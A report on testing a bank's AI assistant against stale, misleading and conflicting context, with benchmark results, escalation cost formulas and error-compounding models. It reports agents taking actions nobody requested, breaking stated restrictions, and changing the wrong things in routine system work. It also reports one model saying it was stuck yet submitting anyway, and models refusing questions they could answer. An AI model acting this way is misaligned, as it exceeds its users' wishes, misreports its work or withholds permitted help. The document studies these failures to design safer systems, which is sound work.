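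Newer models do better on the benchmark. Sierra, which developed it and sells customer-service agents, tested 11 more recent model variants and let each one choose how to search. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came first, with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Sierra describes this pass^4 as more than double the 9.3% at launch, but it is only about one and a half times the 13.4% that the original researchers report as their best. Sierra also found that many models complete the expected actions and then add others that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when replacing a card. A test that checks only for the expected command would miss these extra actions.

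Scores have risen further since. On 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The gap between first and third is smaller than one task in 97, so the order means little. These models have to find the documents themselves, yet they beat the late-2025 models that were given the right ones. They still fail about half of the tasks. Artificial Analysis doesn't report pass^4, and neither it nor Sierra reports how the newer models perform when given the right documents, so it is unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from searching and how much from using what the search returns.

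### Irrelevant documents that look relevant

Shi and colleagues tested skipping the search and putting the whole document store in the context, using the models whose input limits allowed it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at about 12%. Both had scored about 33% when given only the necessary documents.

This comes close to a paired test for irrelevant text, since the tasks were the same and the necessary documents were present both times. The extra pages were true and current, but they described the same bank's other cards, accounts and procedures. Adding them lowered the models' scores by about 21 points. GPT-5.2 did better when it had to search, even though it missed many documents, than when it was given all of them.

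Length may account for some of the loss. The full store runs to about 195,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads, and models can lose accuracy on long inputs whatever the content. To separate the effect of length from that of content, a tester could add a similar amount of text about gardening instead and see whether accuracy falls as far. The models also date from late 2025, and neither newer set of results includes this condition. The bank could run a smaller test on its own assistant by adding four pages about other kinds of card to the current lost-card page and counting how often the action changes.

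### A stale note with a newer date

When the old policy page is the only one in the context, even an excellent model has little evidence that it is outdated. The harder case is when the context also contains the correct information. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between two sources the model relies on. These may be two documents, a document and a tool result, or either of these and what the model learned in training.

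Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested both situations on four Qwen3 models. These have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading commercial models. In each of the 300 scenarios, the model had to choose between three actions, such as which meeting room to book. In half of the scenarios, a stored note was the only source for the answer. When that note was outdated, the models acted on it in 92% to 100% of cases.

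In the other half, the context also contained the current value, presented as a dated entry from an authoritative source. Without an outdated note, the models chose correctly at least 98% of the time. A plain outdated note misled the smallest model in 19% of cases and the three larger ones almost never. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look progressively more current, for example by giving it a later date than the true entry. At the strongest setting, the smallest model followed the outdated note in 63% of cases, the next two in 72% and 93%, and the largest in 100%.

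The 8-billion-parameter model's pass-through rate for the same wrong fact went from 0 to 100 points because of how the note looked. A single rate for "stale documents" would hide this difference. Testers need at least one version in which the old text keeps its true date and one in which it has a newer date than the current text. The second is realistic because copied hospital notes and pages reloaded every night can have new dates and old contents.

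The researchers varied the date, label, source and position of the note separately. A newer date raised reliance on the outdated note by an average of 52 and 56 points in the two larger models, and by 26 and 15 points in the two smaller ones. A difference of one day was enough to produce this effect. The larger models also read the dates more accurately, which suggests they were misled because they noticed the date and trusted it, but the experiment does not establish the cause. An official-sounding source had a much weaker effect.

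Hu and Ramachandran also compared ways of handling the conflict. With both values in the context and nothing to distinguish them, accuracy was between 37% and 49%. Adding the source and time of each item raised it to 79%, 72%, 90% and 95%, again from the smallest model to the largest. Removing the outdated item beforehand raised it to 95% for the smallest model and 100% for the rest. A written instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect on accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

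Part of the advantage of resolving conflicts beforehand comes from the setup of that comparison, because the researchers already knew which item was outdated. A real system has to identify the outdated item and will sometimes remove the wrong one. Even so, the result supports settling conflicts in code first and giving the model reliable dates and sources for whatever remains.

The effect of a newer date also appeared in the study's tests of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so it is not limited to Qwen. The three smaller Qwen models followed the same wrong text more often when it was presented as a document instead of a stored note, so the problem extends to retrieved pages. But the "authoritative source" was text in the prompt, not a live tool call, and the study has no results for large commercial models. The bank therefore has good reason to test its own assistant on misdated pages,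 but it can't use the study to estimate the result.

### Recognising an outdated fact and acting on the new one

Showing the model both pages and asking which policy is in force may not be an adequate test, because a model that answers correctly may still act incorrectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that correct answers to such questions do not predict correct behaviour. It uses 400 scenarios in which something a user says later makes an earlier statement obsolete without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that he has broken his leg. Both statements are in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens, mostly about other things.

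The researchers then gave each model three kinds of requests. They asked directly whether the user still cycles to work. They asked for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", which assumes the outdated fact is still true. And they asked for a commuting plan for the week, with no hint that anything had changed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall accuracy, 55.2%. When both statements were about the same fact, such as the city where the user lives, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly. It responded suitably to 71% of requests without a hint but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact. The corresponding figures for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B were 76%, 39% and 4%. Accuracy was generally lower in cases like the broken leg, where the model has to infer that a change in one fact affects another.

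Customers often build assumptions into their requests. Someone who lost a card last year may write, "I know you have to cancel it, so please go ahead." The paired test should include messages like this, since an assistant that applies the current page to a neutral request may not do so when the customer assumes the old rule still applies.

Retrieving the new information was not enough to fix the problem. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that stores notes and searches them, running on the older model GPT-4o-mini. When a request assumed the old fact, the search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the system still failed in 99% of those cases.

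These percentages may not apply directly to an agent with tools, because the models wrote advice and took no actions. Another language model judged the responses, though it agreed with people in 95.8% of the cases checked. Some of the intended answers are also debatable. One example treats a scorpion in a user's boot as evidence that he no longer lives in Portland, but he might be travelling. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones may well score higher. The gap between recognising a change and acting on it is the more useful finding, because it appeared in the strongest model as well as in weaker ones.

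### When the new value is still inside the model

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that in many cases where a model answered with an old value, it had registered the new one and still retained it during processing. They gave models long conversations in which a user's preferences changed several times, then asked for the current preference. When the models were wrong, they mostly returned an earlier value of the right preference. In a simpler test that repeatedly reassigned a single variable, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers were old values of that variable.

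The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model just before it answers and estimates which preference is current. On dialogues where the model had answered with an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a check, the probability fell to between 3% and 6%. The current value was therefore still available inside the models, although a probe cannot show that they used it.

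The errors seem to arise when the model selects which value to use. A language model weighs the parts of its input through a mechanism called attention. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19 points higher when the answer was wrong. Several old values can together outweigh a single new one. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors in several open models, but this requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not have.

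A customer can control how often old values appear in the context and where. In Qwen, moving a mention of an old preference closer to the question raised the rate of answers that used the old value from 15% to 37%, even though the text explicitly described the preference as a past one. GPT-4o made no such errors in the same test. A similar risk arises when a harness adds a summary such as "previously, we cancelled lost cards" at the end of a long context, so the summary should state the current rule and omit the old one.

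The probing results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can repeat them on commercial models. But the behaviour persists in newer models when the history is complicated enough. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 warehouse and software logs, each with 2,048 operations that moved items between slots, and asked models what a particular slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of the 40 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18, though Opus ran out of output space on nine others. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given a snapshot of the final state instead of the log.

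Current models do well on moderately complicated material. In purchasing and scheduling problems with revised constraints, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the exceptions were unusable or interrupted outputs. GPT-5 and Gemini also handled 256 outdated values of one variable without a mistake, while GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts. Designers should still avoid making the model work out the current state from a long history. If the assistant needs to know whether a card is active, the harness should supply the card's current status from the database rather than a year of status changes.

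### When the customer or the records disagree

Conflicts can also arise outside documents, when a customer states something false or two live records disagree. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks with simulated customers and working tools. In 71 tasks, the user states a falsehood about the world. For example, a user says that sushi comes from Korea and asks the agent to calculate an import tariff on that basis. In 93, a shopper gives an email address that matches an account but a name that does not. In the remaining 74, a personal assistant finds an expired and an active record for the same contact, and the user asks for the expired one.

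A model succeeds only if it explicitly identifies the conflict and neither reveals nor changes protected information. These are the success rates after human checking:

| Model | False claim about the world | Mismatched identity | Conflicting contact records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38% | 46% | 34% |
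| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 12% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 51% | 19% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |

Models that handled one kind of conflict well did not reliably handle the others well. Gemini 3 Flash was the best model at choosing between contact records and the worst at correcting false claims. A buyer who chose a model by its average score could get one that is weak at the conflict their business faces most often. Newer models were not better at every kind of conflict either. MiniMax-M3, one of three recent models that the researchers added after their first round, had the highest score for false claims but one of the lower scores for mismatched identity.

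Each model attempted each task once, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. Because every task contains a conflict, calculating pass-through rates would require results for the same tasks with the conflict removed. The scores also count some harmless runs as failures, because an agent that protects the account but never mentions the mismatch does not succeed. Apart from GPT-5.1, the models tested are smaller commercial models and models with published weights. They include none of the strongest systems of late 2026, so the results provide little evidence of how those systems would perform.

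The bank should not depend on the model to catch mismatched identity. Lyu and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check identity and permissions whatever the model concludes. The model's own score matters for conflicts that software cannot recognise, such as a customer's mistaken belief about the policy.

### Testing a repair with good and bad retrieval

When a paired test exposes a weakness, rerunning it can show whether a fix works, but the result can depend on the context the model is given. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*. They gave agents on the τ-Knowledge tasks written instructions for conducting a conversation, following banking procedures and searching the documents. They compared five models with and without these instructions, once with the right documents supplied and once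 with ordinary embedding search.

Averaged over all conditions, the instructions did not improve success. Lim and colleagues then looked only at tasks that an agent passed either with the instructions or without them, but not both. The version with instructions passed 42% of these tasks when given the right documents and 63% when it used embedding search, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). They conclude that the instructions make up for information the search missed but add little when the documents already contain it. A bank that tested the instructions only on sound contexts might have discarded them, although its real assistant will work with imperfect ones.

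The same experiment supports scoring the final state rather than each step. In all ten combinations of model and search condition, the instructions made agents fill in the fields of their write actions more accurately. But the number of completed tasks did not rise with accuracy, because a typical task needed eight write actions and all of them had to be right.

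## Setting the rule for acting, checking, asking or stopping

To decide whether its assistant should cancel cards without a person involved, the bank needs to know the assistant's error rate from testing, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much effort it would take to avoid one. When the model proposes an action, the system can carry it out, check it against another record, ask the customer a question, escalate the case or stop. The bank can leave that choice to the model or write a rule into the harness.

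### When acting alone pays

The rule needs four numbers. *G* is the gain from a right action, *L* is the loss from a wrong one, *c* is the cost of escalation, and *p* is the probability that the proposed action is wrong. If the assistant acts alone, the average result is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Assume for now that the person who takes over always decides correctly. Escalation then brings the full gain minus its cost, G − c. Acting alone is better when the first amount exceeds the second, which simplifies to:

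p < c / (G + L)

The rule includes both the gain and the loss because a wrong action does harm and also loses the benefit of the right one. If people make mistakes too, the limit rises by their error rate.

Suppose handling a lost card correctly is worth $10 and escalation costs $6 in staff time and waiting. A wrong cancellation costs $500, mostly through failed payments and customers who leave. The error-rate limit for cancelling is then 6 / 510, or about 1.2%. A wrong freeze costs $20, so its limit is 6 / 30, or 20%. At a 5% error rate, about what the earlier tests and audit implied, the assistant may freeze cards on its own but not cancel them.

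The $500 is a guess, but the bank doesn't need a precise figure. At a 5% error rate, the answer changes only if a wrong action costs less than $110, because 6 / (10 + 110) = 5%. Almost everyone would put the loss from a wrong cancellation above $110 and the loss from a wrong freeze below it. The loss should include harm to the customer, such as a missed rent payment, even if she never claims the money back. If the bank counts only its own costs, it will set the allowed error rate too high.

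The error rate must be the share of proposed cancellations that are wrong, not the share of all requests. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 customers have unrecognised transactions, and the assistant correctly cancels all their cards but also cancels 500 other customers' cards by mistake. It made a mistake on 5% of requests, but 17% of its cancellations (500 of 3,000) were wrong. The examples below assume that the bank has measured each action separately and found a 5% error rate for both.

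### Adding a check before the action

Escalating every cancellation is safe but expensive, so the bank might add a check and escalate only the cases it flags. Suppose the check flags 80% of wrong proposals and 5% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 proposed cancellations, 500 are wrong. The check flags 400 of these and 475 of the 9,500 correct ones, so staff handle 875 cases for $5,250. The 100 errors it misses cost $510 each, or $51,000. The total is $56,250, or $5.63 per cancellation, plus the cost of the check.

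The same calculation for each rule gives these average costs, compared with a perfect assistant that needs no help:

| Rule | Cost per cancellation | Cost per freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | $25.50 | $1.50 |
| Escalate every case | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Escalate flagged cases only | $5.63 plus the check | $0.83 plus the check |

For cancellations, the check saves at most 37 cents compared with escalating everything, so a check that costs 50 cents is not worth buying. If it caught fewer than about 79% of errors, escalating everything would be cheaper even if the check were free, because the error rate among the cases it passed would exceed the 1.2% limit. With the check as described, 1.1% of the unflagged cancellations are still wrong, just under the limit.

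The 80% also has to hold for errors caused by flawed context. A second model that reads the same outdated page will probably approve the same wrong cancellation, even if it is good at catching reasoning errors. The bank should measure how well the check works on the flawed contexts from its paired tests.

### Why the model's confidence is a poor guide

If the probability of error in each case were known, the assistant could act on the safe cases and escalate the rest without a check. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives such a rule for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one. The small model updates its estimate of success as it works and hands the task over when doing so has a higher expected value than continuing. The proofs show that the rule's performance depends on whether these estimates are calibrated. Most of the supporting evidence comes from simulations.

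Confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that a model is right in 90% of the cases where it claims 90%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share correct − average confidence|

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions with retrieved passages. The models' average errors, measured as the gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. A model that always claimed 90% confidence and was right half the time would score 0.4. The models' confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were right. When a right and a wrong answer were paired at random, the right one had the higher confidence only 55% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

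The effect of flawed context is more worrying for the bank. When Liu and colleagues added two passages that contradicted the correct one, the models' confidence no longer matched their accuracy, because they stayed about as confident as before. Two irrelevant passages made them more confident on average. An assistant that behaved the same way would report its highest confidence when its context contained several pages about other kinds of card. The study did not include large commercial models, which may be better calibrated. Even so, the bank would have to confirm that cases with high stated confidence go wrong less than 1.2% of the time, which takes at least 255 such cases with no errors.

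Another method is to run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. This can expose errors that vary from run to run, such as a misread number. It is little help when a page is stale, because every run uses the same page. The small models that Hu and Ramachandran tested nearly always followed an outdated note when it was their only source, so repeated runs would usually have produced the same wrong action.

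### Whether the context is sufficient

A system can check whether its context contains enough information to decide, instead of relying on how confident the model is. The idea comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, it is enough. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of 115 human-labelled examples.

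Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models less willing to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is intended, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient. Declining every such question would lose too many correct answers, because the models still got 35% to 62% of them right, sometimes from memory and sometimes by luck. Combining a judgement of whether the context was sufficient with the model's stated confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. This compromise is less useful for an assistant that cancels cards, because it should not take an irreversible action based on a guess, even one that might turn out to be right.

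Those models date from 2024, and later work has mostly confirmed that instructing a model to decline is not enough. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on flawed contexts. On tasks involving several documents, even leading models correctly judged whether to refuse less than half the time, and neither larger model size nor longer reasoning improved the results. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of such questions, and some also refused more than a quarter of the questions they could have answered.

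Chen and colleagues therefore moved the judgement out of the answering model and into a small scorer. The scorer checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient as a set. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, it ranked the sufficient one higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model. The scorer takes about 37 milliseconds. To turn its ranking into a rule, someone still has to choose the score below which the system escalates, using cases from their own business.

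That choice determines which errors the check makes. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a system that keeps searching until a judging model rates the evidence sufficient. The judging model wrongly passed 6.4% of insufficient contexts and wrongly flagged 31.6% of sufficient ones. If a check on the bank's assistant had the same error rates, it would send 35% of cases to staff. That would still cut the cost per cancellation to $3.72, compared with $5.63 for the earlier check, because each missed error is so expensive. But it would raise the cost per freeze to $2.18, compared with $1.50 for acting alone, so a check that saves money on cancellations can be too strict for freezes.

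A request may also include enough information for one part but not another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the documents answer only in part, where a model should decline some parts and answer the rest. A customer who asks her bank to freeze her card and refund a charge may give enough information for the freeze but not the refund. A check that returns one result for the whole message would delay the freeze unnecessarily.

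### A stale page passes the sufficiency test

The definition of sufficient context deliberately includes contexts that support a wrong answer, because the right answer isn't available to the system in advance. The bank's old policy page is therefore sufficient, since it covers lost cards and gives a clear instruction. Even a perfect sufficiency check should accept it.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this difference on three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with several versions of its context. In one, the passages lacked the answer. In another, Setiawan had replaced the correct name, year or number in a passage with a wrong one. Setiawan told the models to decline if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing but 42% when it had been replaced, and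 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason first about whether the context was sufficient made little difference.

Setiawan then added a second run without any documents. If the model confidently gave a different answer from memory, the system declined. This reduced the share of misleading questions answered to 13%, but it also rejected many correct answers. The method would not suit the bank, because the model has no reliable memory of a private policy and the method accepts the document's answer when the model is unsure. If public guidance changed recently, the model may remember the old version, which would match the outdated page, so the check would miss the error.

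The bank therefore needs to check separately whether the context includes every fact the action requires and whether those facts are current. Ordinary code can do much of the second check.

### Choosing what to verify

Looking things up takes time and money, so an agent with many notes and documents can verify only some of them. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied which ones agents choose to verify. In the main scenario, an agent had six one-line notes about a company's marketing, each linked to the record behind it, and could open only two records. According to one note, a discount had hurt customer retention and the company should not use it again. A newer record had withdrawn this ban, but the note still included it. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

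The agents opened the record behind the ban in about one run in five, less often than the one in three expected from picking two records at random. When Nakayashiki removed only the ban from the note, the agents opened that record in about two-thirds of runs, so they checked less when the note read as a settled rule. In the first experiment, 116 of 150 decisions (77%) followed the outdated ban. All 32 agents that opened the newer record chose the discount, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not.

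The models included recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ten models from other developers showed the same pattern. Replacing one of the agent's two checks with the record behind the ban raised the number of up-to-date decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150, but this required knowing which note was outdated. Adding one sentence that told agents to prefer notes stating a limit on an option under consideration was more practical. In a version with three such notes, it raised the number of up-to-date decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. Showing the date of the latest record beside each note had no clear effect. With four checks instead of two, the agents found the right record 89% of the time without help.

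The one-sentence rule worked in a small, constructed scenario where the outdated note happened to concern the most attractive option, so it may do worse elsewhere. The agents in that scenario missed an opportunity by obeying an old ban, which is the reverse of the bank assistant's mistake of destroying something by following an old instruction. Nakayashiki also counted every option other than the discount as following the old note, although a few agents that had read the newer record had defensible reasons for choosing something else.

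The threshold helps decide what to check. A lookup is worth the number of errors it would prevent multiplied by the cost of each. In the earlier tests, the old page caused about 205 wrong actions in 10,000 requests, at $510 each. Confirming the version of the lost-card policy is therefore worth about $10 per request, and it costs a fraction of a cent. Confirming a branch's opening hours is worth almost nothing. The bank knows in advance which page governs cancellations, so the harness can verify it every time and the model doesn't have to decide whether to check.

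### Whether agents ask when something is missing

Some facts are in no document. For example, only the customer knows whether she recognises a transaction, so the assistant has to ask her, and current agents often don't. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. Agents could recover the correct information by asking a simulated colleague specific questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. On the programming tasks, no model got above 10%.

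An agent solves a task in these tests only if it fills every gap, so missing one of four questions is enough to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and GPT-5.4 only 23%, and nearly half of the questions each asked were irrelevant. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of its failures it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more often. Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues improved a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions, and the improvement carried over between database and programming tasks in both directions.

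Agents are especially unlikely to ask about what they are not allowed to do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with complete instructions and with parts missing or vague. When the restrictions were missing, agents finished the work as often as with complete instructions, in about 77% of runs, but obeyed the restrictions in only 5%. Blaming the agents for this is partly unfair, because they never saw the restrictions. But when the restrictions were present but vague, agents still broke them in more than half of the runs. Across all the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and 27% in the fourth. How often they asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so a company can change how often its agent asks without changing the model.

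The timing of questions also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, when an agent may already have changed something. An agent can't avoid this by asking everything at the start, because many gaps appear only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task but not explore the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore.

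The best time to ask the customer is just before the write action that depends on her answer. The harness can block the cancellation until the conversation contains a question about recent transactions and her reply. It should also check the bank's own systems before asking her. Agents are not reliable at this kind of lookup either. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents deliberately vague requests in simulated apps such as Slack, and even strong models often failed to find information available there.

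### Caution that makes a system useless

All this checking, asking and escalating could defeat the purpose of an agent. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only written instructions to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. Some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested refused to answer many questions even though they had the documents to do so. Customers who get a question for every request will soon phone the bank instead, and staff who receive hundreds of needless escalations will stop reading them closely.

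This is a good argument against using one level of caution for the whole system. If the bank applied the 1.2% limit to every action, its assistant would escalate every freeze, at $6.00 each instead of $1.50. Each cancellation would cost $25.50 if the bank applied the 20% limit throughout. With a separate limit for each action, the assistant freezes cards immediately and escalates only cancellations, which are much less common than freezes. Most requests involve no write action, so neither limit applies to them.

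Models seem to adjust their caution to the stakes only weakly. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 requests for routine work on computer systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They varied how clearly each request described the action and its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The agents changed the wrong thing or changed too much in 56% to 68% of cases. The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, but the introduction gives it as a share of runs in which the agent acted. Signs that a mistake would spread barely reduced the agents' willingness to go ahead. There was no confirmation step, so only the agents' own judgement restrained them. The limits therefore belong in the harness, where the bank can set them for each tool and change them when its costs or error rates change.

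A reversible action can also make it safer to wait. For example, when no staff are on duty at night, the assistant can freeze the card, and the customer can safely wait until morning for someone to decide on the cancellation. A transfer to a new payee has no equivalent step, because the money either leaves the account or stays. If the error probability is above the limit and nobody is available, the assistant should stop without sending the money and tell the customer when someone will look at her request.

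## Estimating how errors build up over many steps

The bank's 1.2% limit for cancelling a card applies to a single proposed action, but some jobs need many actions. When a customer moves to a new account, the assistant might need 20 steps to list her regular payments, set up each one again, cancel the old ones, transfer the balance and close the old account. Even if the bank knows the error rate for each step, it still has to work out the error rate for the whole job.

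### Multiplying the steps

If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, all *t* steps succeed with probability *p^t*. At 98% per step, 20 steps all succeed 67% of the time (0.98^20), so something would go wrong for one customer in three. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

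H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the assistant gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of completing every step correctly falls to one half after about 34 steps. At 99%, this takes about 69 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles that number. To complete 95% of 20-step moves correctly, the assistant would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

The formula can also estimate the success rate per step from the share of tasks completed. In the banking tests by Shi and colleagues, the best model with the right documents completed 39.7% of tasks, which needed 9.5 tool calls on average. That corresponds to a success rate of about 91% per call, but the estimate is rough because the tasks varied in length and difficulty.

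Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that every step is equally reliable, that steps are independent and that the system never corrects a mistake. Steps are often not independent. Suppose one customer in 50 has a joint account, and the assistant misreads joint accounts at every step but makes no other mistakes. The average error rate is still 2% per step, but 98% of moves succeed instead of the 67% the formula gives. A stale page has a similar effect, because it causes the same mistake in every step that relies on it. The bank should therefore count successful jobs as well as successful steps.

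### Adding recovery

An agent may notice a mistake and correct it. Let *e* be the probability that a sound run goes wrong at a given step, and *r* the probability that a run in error recovers at a given step. The share of runs in error after *t* steps is:

e / (e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)^t)

With *e* at 2% and *r* at 20%, about 9% of runs are in error at step 20, compared with 33% without recovery. The share then stays at about 9% however long the job continues, because runs recover as fast as others go wrong.

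The recovery rate depends on whether anything reveals the mistake. A payment system reveals a mistyped account number immediately by rejecting it. But the assistant may never read anything that contradicts an outdated policy page, so the recovery rate for that kind of error could be close to zero. The bank can measure the rate for each kind of error by planting one early in a test run and counting the steps until the assistant corrects it.

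### Why write actions remove recovery

The 9% includes only the runs that are in error at step 20. A third of all runs still go wrong at some point, and a write action can make a temporary error permanent. If the assistant misreads an account number at step 6 and notices at step 8, the mistake is harmless unless it sent money at step 7. The recovery rate for an irreversible action is zero. A reversible action leaves some chance of recovery, but correcting it takes another action, which can also go wrong.

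The timing of write actions therefore affects the result. The table uses the same error and recovery rates as before and assumes that a write action is wrong whenever the run is in error.

| Write actions in a 20-step job | Runs with at least one wrong write action |
|---|---|
| One, at step 20 | 9% |
| Four, at steps 17 to 20 | 14% |
| Four, at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 23% |
| One at every step | 33% |

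The assistant should therefore finish as much reading and checking as possible before its first write action, and leave irreversible actions until last. This isn't always possible, since the new account has to exist before the assistant can set up payments on it. Even the best case in the table may not be good enough. If closing an account by mistake does as much harm as cancelling a card by mistake, a 9% error rate is far above the 1.2% limit.

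### Total distortion grows in a straight line

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, conclude that errors across a sequence of tool calls grow linearly and that this rules out exponential failure. Their calculation measures something different from the product formula, in which success falls exponentially, although the two seem to contradict each other.

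Fan and colleagues give each response a distortion score between 0 and 1, which measures how far it is from the facts it should contain:

Δ = (1 − λ) × fact mismatch + λ × difference in meaning

The fact mismatch is 1 − (shared weight / total weight), where shared weight is the weight of the facts in both the response and the correct set, and total weight is the weight of all facts in either. The difference in meaning is (1 − cosine) / 2, where cosine is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the response and the correct facts. Each call's score combines these two measures, and λ sets the balance between them. Cumulative distortion is the sum of the scores over *T* calls.

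The analysis assumes that a model's responses change only gradually as its input changes, and that the influence of each response shrinks by a factor β at each step. If one response can directly affect up to *B* later queries, β × *B* must be below 1. Another number, α, limits how strongly a change in one response can alter later ones.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Here the martingale is the best forecast of the final total, updated after each response. One response can shift the forecast by at most 1 + α / (1 − βB). A standard theorem, Azuma's inequality, then limits how far the total can exceed its expected value. With probability at least 1 − η, the excess is below:

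(1 + α / (1 − βB)) × √(2T × ln(1/η))

Making four times as many calls roughly quadruples the expected distortion but only doubles the allowed excess above it, so the total becomes more predictable relative to its size. The limit is of little use for short jobs. In tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, distortion grew by about 0.5 per call, which gives an expected total of 5 over ten calls. Even if no response influenced another (α = 0), the formula at 95% confidence would allow an excess of 7.7. The resulting limit of 12.7 is higher than the maximum possible total of 10. At that rate, the limit falls below the maximum only for jobs of more than about 24 calls.

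If each step independently has a 2% chance of error, the expected number of wrong steps grows linearly, from 0.4 in a 20-step job to 2 in a 100-step job, while the chance of no wrong steps falls exponentially, from 67% to 13%. The bank needs the second figure, because one wrong payment is enough to spoil a customer's move. Distortion is also a poor measure of harm. A response that gets nine of ten equally weighted facts right but replaces "freeze" with "cancel" has a fact mismatch of only 0.18.

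The assumption that influence fades may suit a remark early in a conversation, but it doesn't suit a lasting fact, such as an account being closed, which is still true 50 steps later. Two of the paper's practical findings also need careful interpretation. The reported 80% reduction in distortion comes from raising λ from 0 to 1, which changes how the score works, not how accurate the facts are. The advice to return to authoritative sources about every nine steps comes from calculating when influence falls below 5% if β is 0.7, and it ignores when the agent makes its write actions.

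### Earlier mistakes can lead to new ones

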